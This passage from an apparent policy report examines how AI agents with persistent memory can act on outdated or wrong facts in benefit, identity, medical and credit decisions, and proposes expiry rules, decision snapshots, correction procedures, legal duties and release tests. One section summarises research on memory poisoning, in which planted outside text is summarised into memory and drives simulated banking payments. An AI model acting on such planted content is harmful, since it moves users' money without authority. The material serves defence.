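Most of the gain came from listing the matches separately. Replacing the model with code in the final step added only two points on average and nothing on the longest histories. The direct method also ran with more randomness, so some of the improvement may come from that difference. Code is still easier to audit, because it always makes the same choice from the same list and an official can read its rule.

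That consistency is useful only if the version numbers are right. If the code went by write dates, it would pick the summary rewritten on 1 May every time. The rule should instead look for the value whose validity interval includes the decision date, and send the case to a person if it finds two.

The method answered 26 of 45 more natural questions correctly, against 29 for a direct answer, a difference small enough to be chance. One question it got wrong was about a previous status, and a rule that always returns the newest value can't answer such questions. Appeals often depend on them. Decisions that combine several facts also remain difficult. When Reddy and Challaram applied the method to each link in a chain of facts, accuracy on the longest histories was 27% with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o.

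### Expiry by type of fact

A system can only settle a conflict if it has received the new value. Expiry dates deal with unreported changes by making the agent confirm a fact after a set time.

Suppose a type of fact changes at a rate λ, and the agency will tolerate a probability *s* that an entry is already out of date when the agent uses it. The longest acceptable time between checks is then

*T* = −ln(1 − *s*) / λ.

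If the agency accepts a 5% risk that a stored fact is out of date, a fact with a 3% chance of changing each month needs checking about every seven weeks, while one with a 0.3% chance can wait 17 months. The agency would have to estimate these rates from its own records. It could also set a lower risk limit for facts that might lead to a refusal.

| Type of fact | When the entry expires | What the agent does then |
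|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Never | Uses it unless someone disputes it |
| Income | After a few weeks, and before any refusal | Reads the official record or asks the applicant |
| "Identity verified" | At the end of the login session | Requires a new check |
| Severe allergy | Never automatically | Keeps the warning and asks about later tests |
| Unconfirmed report from a neighbour | After a short period for enquiries | Stops using it unless someone has confirmed it |

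These periods are examples, and the case for them rests on arithmetic and on the earlier evidence from each field.

The expiry period should start when a source last confirmed the fact. If each new summary restarted it, an agent could keep the $3,400 figure from ever expiring by rewriting its own notes. With a one-month period starting on 10 March, the figure would have expired on 10 April, well before the refusal.

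Some agents instead gradually lower an entry's search ranking as it ages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this as sufficient for most short-lived agents. This method is a poor fit for decisions about people, because an old income figure can still rank first if memory contains nothing newer, and a true allergy can rank too low to be retrieved.

### Decision snapshots

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* claims that an append-only history makes it possible to reconstruct exactly what an agent believed at a past decision. This is too strong for most agents, because the history doesn't show which entries the model received. A decision snapshot does. For the refusal of 5 May it should contain:

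- every retrieved entry, with its text, dates and source
- every value the agent read from a database, and the time it read it
- the eligibility rule, the instructions and the version of the model
- the agent's output and the action that followed

The official could then see that the agent had received the $3,400 figure and had never queried the database. The missing query is as important as the figure because the agency can use it to identify what to fix.

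*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes a design that would produce part of this record automatically. Agents can only propose changes. A separate program checks each proposal against fixed rules and adds exactly one entry to a permanent log, whether it accepts or refuses. In Sterling's example, two agents share a $100,000 budget. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each proposal looks affordable to the agent making it. The program can accept one and refuse the other, recording which rule the refused proposal would have broken.

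An agency could add a rule that no agent may refuse a claim because of income unless the income figure was read from the database that day. The program would have rejected the agent's 5 May refusal and logged the reason. Sterling has a mathematical proof that the design preserves its rules and records every decision, but warns that real software has bugs and that the design will enforce a badly written rule just as reliably. For example, a rule that checked only whether the stored income exceeded $2,500 would have let the refusal through.

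### Carrying a correction forward

When an official corrects an entry, software can follow the derived-from links to everything that relied on it. In the benefit case, the correction of 20 May would proceed as follows:

1. The software closes the $3,400 entry and immediately stops the agent from using anything derived from it.
2. It recalculates "income above programme limit" from the new figure, which changes the summary to "below programme limit".
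3. It marks the old estimate of affordable rent as unknown, and the agent asks the applicant.
4. It keeps "Claim refused, over income", which is a true record of what happened, but adds a note that the income was wrong.
5. It searches the decision snapshots for the corrected entry and anything derived from it, and sends the refusal of 5 May to an official to reopen.

The software should recheck derived entries instead of deleting them, since some have other support. If the summary had also been based on a second, correct source of income, it might still be true. *MAP-Graph* (2026) tracks how shared memories derive from one another and uses those links to identify affected entries and restrict actions. It doesn't claim to determine automatically which entries are still true.

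Links can also stop an agent from acting on information from an untrustworthy source. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives each entry a digital signature, a list of the entries that influenced it and a weight for each influence. If an entry descends from an outside source through a chain of sufficiently strong links, the agent can still read it but can't use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment. Signatures alone wouldn't achieve this, because when an agent summarises a false web page, the summary carries the agent's own valid signature.

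In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The researchers also ran six simulated banking attacks against a model. In a deliberately vulnerable set-up, all six succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. Under ordinary conditions, only one of the six succeeded without a defence, so the model already resisted the other five.

Protection weakens as summaries build on summaries. In one test, the weight of the link at step *K* was

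*w*_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K* − 1),

which falls from 0.9 at the first step to about 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. A system that ignored links weaker than 0.30 would therefore lose track of the outside source at the fifth step. Ouyang and Hou advise a threshold of 0.10 or less for chains of that length. A lower threshold makes the system count weaker influences too, so it will probably block more harmless entries.

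MemLineage addresses planted text but not honest mistakes. It treats what users type as trusted, so it would have accepted the applicant's own $3,400 figure, or a neighbour's rumour typed in by a caseworker. An agency could still use the same links to find what to correct, but it is uncertain how complete they would be in practice. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for tracing agents' behaviour and found none that tests the whole chain from source to outcome.

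### Cost, privacy and the risks of a detailed history

The simple controls need little computing time or storage. Pattern checks and signatures take less than a millisecond. If each snapshot contained 10,000 tokens, or roughly 40 kilobytes of text, the snapshots for 50,000 decisions a month would take up about 2 gigabytes.

Having a model recheck old entries costs more. CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per test case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, the best existing system in the same test. For 50,000 households with similarly long histories, that would be $18,500 instead of $1,000. The extra expense could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough wrongful refusals. Staff time may be the larger expense, because someone has to resolve every disputed or unknown entry.

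The privacy risk is harder to reduce. Besides someone's current address, a complete history reveals when they moved, whom they lived with before and which official asked about the address. This could be dangerous for someone who has left a violent partner. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* describes a store that permanently keeps the text and embedding of every old version. If a retrieval setting is wrong, the agent could also find those versions and use them as current facts.

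A store of disputed, unconfirmed and rejected claims can also turn into a list of suspicions, like the Dutch FSV. An official who opens the audit view and finds three unconfirmed reports that a man is working may think he is probably guilty, even if all three came from the same neighbour.

Deletion also has to cover the audit material. LEDGER's deletion process erases a fact's current and past values and removes conversation turns that mention them, leaving only a marker that something was there. In tests where the user only described what to forget, no deleted value reached the model again. But Islam and colleagues note that the process doesn't cover earlier snapshots, saved responses or logs, which an appeal would depend on. Keeping these records for appeals therefore still conflicts with erasing them, and an agency has to decide in advance how long to keep each type.

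An agency can limit the damage by keeping the history separate from the memory that the agent searches. The agent would have access only to current entries. Officials handling an appeal could open the snapshot for that case, and the system would log each access. Snapshots could expire once the appeal period and any legal retention period had passed.

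## Controls on the decision: notice, correction, review and release tests

A memory with dates, sources and write gates can still hold an outdated income if nobody has told the agency about the change, and often only the applicant knows about it. The agency therefore has to show people the facts it is about to use against them and have a way to undo decisions when those facts turn out to be wrong.

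### Contesting a decision

The following procedure is a proposal that borrows from the US rules on welfare hearings, medical records and credit files. The agent may approve a benefit claim itself but can only propose a refusal. On 5 May, the household's refusal would have had to pass through these steps:

1. Software reads the official database again. In the benefit case it finds $1,900, and the refusal goes no further.
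2. If the database doesn't settle the matter, the agency sends the household every fact behind the proposal, with its value, date and source. The notice might read: "We have your monthly income as $3,400, from your message of 10 March. You would qualify below $2,500. Is this figure still right?"
3. The household has 14 days to answer, by phone or in writing. If it disputes the figure, the agent stops using it while the agency checks.
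4. A reviewer who had no part in the proposal examines the sources, then confirms the refusal or overturns it.
5. If the fact was wrong, the agency corrects it, informs anyone who received it, and reopens other decisions that relied on it.

When an applicant disputes a stored figure, the agency should stop using it but not replace it on the applicant's word alone, since applicants can be mistaken or lie. The agency also shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Robodebt raised debts against people who hadn't answered letters, and US states ended families' Medicaid coverage because they hadn't returned forms. Someone who doesn't reply may have moved or be in hospital, so the agency should refuse a claim over a stored entry such as "He is employed" only if a source outside the agent's memory confirms it.

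Waiting costs money when people are already receiving a benefit. Suppose an agency proposes to stop 1,000 payments of $300 a month and is right about 900 of them. Holding them all for 14 days costs about $126,000 in payments to people who no longer qualify. Without the hold, the other 100 households would together lose $30,000 a month until their appeals succeeded. In dollars alone, their losses would exceed the cost of the hold only if appeals took more than about four months. The better argument for the hold is that $300 matters far more to a household that can't buy food than to the agency. Reading the database first reduces how many cases have to wait.

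An agency should disclose an alleged fact before acting on it, even in a fraud investigation. To address investigators' concern that a notice warns the suspect, the agency could delay it for a short, fixed period with a supervisor's approval. It could also withhold an informant's name.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose the reviewer receives only the agent's summary, "Monthly income $3,400, limit $2,500, refuse." The arithmetic is right, but the income is out of date. Nothing in the summary shows this, so even a careful reviewer would approve the refusal.

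A reviewer with access to the source may not look at it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* People with an automated aid missed events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when it was contradicted by other instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

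Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested rating for each scan that appeared to come from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Neither experiment involved benefit claims or agents with memory, so the size of the effect may differ in those settings.

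These results suggest having the reviewer read the applicant's message, the payslip and the dated database entry, and write down the household's income, before seeing what the agent proposed. This takes longer than approving a summary, so the agency has to allow time for it. The agency also has to avoid penalising reviewers who overturn many cases.

The share of refusals that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of their work, because a low share could mean that the agent is accurate or that the reviewers aren't checking. If 5% of proposed refusals are wrong and reviewers overturn 1% of all proposed refusals, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. An agency can directly measure how many errors reviewers catch by placing invented cases with known mistakes in their queue.

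### Finding and reopening other decisions

Once an official has corrected a fact, the agency has to find the other decisions that relied on it. Let *F* be the corrected entry together with everything derived from it, and let *S*_d be the entries in the snapshot for decision *d*. The agency should reopen every decision for which

*S*_d ∩ *F* ≠ ∅,

meaning that the agent had at least one of the affected entries in front of it. Software then reruns each decision with the corrected fact, and an official looks at those whose outcome changes. Where the person should have received a benefit, the agency can pay the arrears without waiting for an appeal, much as Maryland backdated children's coverage.

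Rerunning a decision with the corrected memory will sometimes show that the agency paid someone too much. The agency can correct future payments, but it shouldn't demand money back automatically, because the corrected memory might also be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how much harm automatic debts can do.

The search misses decisions that were wrong because the agent lacked a fact, such as a correction it failed to retrieve. It also misses decisions without snapshots. For these, the agency could recheck every decision about the household between 10 March, when the $3,400 entered memory, and 20 May, when an official corrected it. If the cause, such as a false note in shared memory, affects many people, the agency has to recheck everyone whose case the agent handled while the fault lasted.

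Other organisations may have acted on the refusal too. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that one faulty eligibility finding could spread across benefit programmes that depend on each other. A housing office that cut the household's rent support because of the refusal wouldn't find the $3,400 in its own records, so the benefits agency has to tell it.

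### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives several of these steps legal force. It covers all four fields, whatever the software. The table shows how it would apply to the benefit case if the agency were in the EU.

| Subject | What the GDPR requires | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date | The agent must not go on treating $3,400 as the current income |
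| Access | On request, provide a copy of the data and any available information about a source other than the person | The copy includes "income above programme limit" |
| Rectification | Correct inaccurate data without undue delay | The agency corrects the summary as well as the figure |
| Restriction | While checking a disputed fact, store it but generally don't use it | The agent can't refuse the claim over the disputed income |
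| Notice to recipients | Tell each recipient about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The housing office learns that the income was wrong |

An organisation normally has a month to answer such a request and can take two more if the request is complex. An agent could make many decisions before the legal deadline, so these requests are too slow to be the only safeguard.

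People can also demand erasure, for instance when an organisation no longer needs their data or has processed it unlawfully. The right has exceptions for legal obligations, public tasks and legal claims. An agency could therefore refuse to erase the $3,400 figure if it needed it for the household's appeal. The household can also ask the agency to keep data that the household needs for its own legal claim. Restricting the use of data will often suit both sides better than erasing it.

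The duty to correct probably covers derived facts about a person too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. It added that the right to rectification doesn't let candidates correct their wrong answers. By the same logic, a household could correct a mistaken entry of "income above programme limit" but couldn't rewrite a transcript that accurately records what it said. How far the duty extends to embeddings and model weights is much less settled.

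Replacing the household's name with a case number wouldn't take the memory outside the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), draft guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators treat such data as personal for the organisation that controls it and for contractors processing it on that organisation's behalf. The data may not be personal for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

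The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin reports that this position would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if the request shows an abusive intention, such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A household that asks to see its file again after a failed correction clearly has an honest reason. The change isn't law, and talks with the European Parliament can begin only when its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

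### Two judgments on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

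The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) makes it doubtful that an agency can avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each refusal. In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for her. The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

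An agent's summary could play the same part. If a caseworker almost always refuses claims marked "income above programme limit", the agent arguably made the decision when it wrote the summary, perhaps weeks earlier. But *SCHUFA* concerned a probability that one company calculated and another used. Its application to agent memory remains untested, and a court could distinguish simply restating someone's income from predicting their behaviour.

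In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and, if necessary, correct it, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025). Under the ruling, the organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

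For an agent, this comes close to requiring a decision snapshot, because an agency can't tell the household which data it used unless it knows which entries the agent retrieved. The Court of Justice of the EU also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and ruled that handing over an algorithm isn't enough. An unexplained export of the agent's memory would probably fail for the same reason. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A vendor therefore couldn't refuse to show a household its entries simply by calling the memory software confidential.

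The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. A Council draft that emerged in early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a final text, an agency shouldn't count on weaker rules.

### The AI Act's logs and explanations

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this category includes AI used to decide eligibility for essential public benefits and healthcare services or to assess creditworthiness. The category excludes credit systems that detect financial fraud and biometric checks whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Some medical software is classed as high-risk on a separate basis,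 as a regulated product.

Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties. The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including benefits and credit (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including some medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |
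| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems to comply |

A private lender's agent already in use when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Its memory could grow for years without any change to the design, and regulators have not yet settled whether such growth could count as a significant change.

High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the Act specifies minimum contents, including the input that led to a match. Osborne Clarke's text contains no such list for benefits or credit. A log showing only that the agent consulted its memory might comply, though a regulator could object that it doesn't make the decision traceable. Six months may also be too short,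 because the agency could delete the log of the 5 May refusal in November and still need to find that decision after a later correction.

The Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can override it and stay aware of automation bias. Another provision, which may be more relevant to memory, requires systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs. For example, a stored note such as "Claim refused, over income" is an output that can become an input to the next decision. But it is unclear whether storing a note counts as learning when the model's weights don't change.

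Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of an adverse decision. It matters most when an official makes the final decision, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, and the GDPR's right to an explanation concerns automated decisions. Article 86 doesn't mention stored facts or their sources, so "Your income was over the limit" might satisfy it even if the person isn't told where the income figure came from.

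The starting date of this right is also debatable. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify benefits and credit systems as high-risk start in December 2027. The most natural reading is that people can't rely on this right until then.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that laws built around predefined risk categories don't adequately cover agents whose decisions people can't see, trace or reverse. This criticism is stronger for personal assistants than for benefits and credit, which the AI Act lists by name. They describe a US draft bill from June 2026 under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and note that Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May, before that law took effect. The OCC's November framework gives US bank examiners more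 specific guidance, but it doesn't cover benefits offices or hospitals.

### Tests before release

An agency should test whether these controls work rather than wait for appeals to find out. Ding and colleagues propose a test protocol, AOEP-v0, that scores both how well a system answers questions and how it changes and repairs its stored information. Their pilot illustrates which necessary records current memory software doesn't expose.

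The following tests are a proposal for the decisions discussed here. The thresholds are judgements, and an agency could set stricter ones.

| Test | Set-up | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated facts | 300 invented households have an old income in memory and a new one in the database; some old entries have misleadingly recent dates, and others survive only as summaries | No refusal relies on the old income |
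| Unchanged facts | 300 households' stored facts are still true | The agent decides at least 95% of cases without asking for needless proof |
| Corrections | An official corrects one fact in each of 300 files that contain summaries and copies, then submits a new claim | No new decision relies on the old value, and the search finds every earlier decision that did |
| Replay | An official with no part in a trial reconstructs 100 of its decisions from their snapshots | Every fact, source and rule matches the testers' separate recording |
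| Human review | 60 invented cases with wrong refusals enter the reviewers' ordinary queue | Reviewers overturn at least 54 |

The test with unchanged facts prevents an agent from passing by treating every memory as unreliable. Testers can also use replay to estimate a suspect entry's influence, by running the model again on each snapshot with and without that entry. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, they need several runs of each version, and release shouldn't depend on reproducing the original wording exactly.

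Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or about 1% for 300 tests. Suppose an agency makes 50,000 decisions a month and 16% of them involve a stale income, as in the earlier example of yearly checks. A 1% failure rate would still let an old figure determine about 80 decisions a month. The calculation also assumes that the invented households resemble real ones.

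The agency should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or its retrieval settings. In the hospital experiment described earlier, false entries that had been harmless began to affect answers when the agent could retrieve more of them. The agency should regularly test the agent on a copy of its working memory as well as on an empty one.

### Error rates by subgroup

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply, including 500 with irregular work. If the agent wrongly refuses 12% of those 500 and 1% of everyone else, the overall error rate is 1.55%.

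The useful measure is the share of eligible people in each group who are wrongly refused. The agency has to establish eligibility from sources outside the agent's memory. It should compare this rate across groups that the law protects from discrimination, people whose circumstances change often, such as seasonal workers, and people who are easily confused with others, such as those with common names.

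Differences in wrongful refusal rates are hard to detect in small groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, an agency needs about 430 eligible people in each group. The simulated benefits agent described earlier had only eight eligible people in its targeted group. An agency can combine several months of data for a small group, but it should investigate a cluster of wrongful refusals without waiting for statistical significance.

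It may also lack the data to make the comparison, since the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity and health. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act include a new legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Analysts can keep these data separate from the agent's memory, so the agent can't use someone's ethnicity to decide a claim.

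### Matching the use of memory to the stakes

The table proposes what agents should be able to do with remembered facts in each field.

| Field | Allow | Restrict | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Remembering contact preferences and renewal dates | Using income or job status only after checking it with the official record or the person | Refusing or stopping a benefit because of an unsourced entry |
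| Identity | Recording that someone passed a check on a certain date | Merging two people's records only with an official's approval | Treating "identity verified" as proof of who is present now |
| Medical | Remembering appointment preferences | Using remembered allergies and medicines as a reason to check the chart and ask the patient | Removing an allergy warning because of a memory entry |
| Credit | Remembering a preferred payment date | Using income from an earlier application only after confirming it | Setting terms or refusing a loan because of a summary such as "weak repayment capacity" |

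Letting the agent approve claims but not refuse them makes sense for benefits, where a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment. The rule doesn't suit loans, because approving one on an outdated income figure can leave the borrower with debts they can't repay. In medicine, wrongly prescribing a drug can be dangerous, and so can wrongly withholding it. Lenders and hospitals therefore need to confirm the facts an agent remembers before they approve a loan or prescribe a drug, as well as before they refuse.
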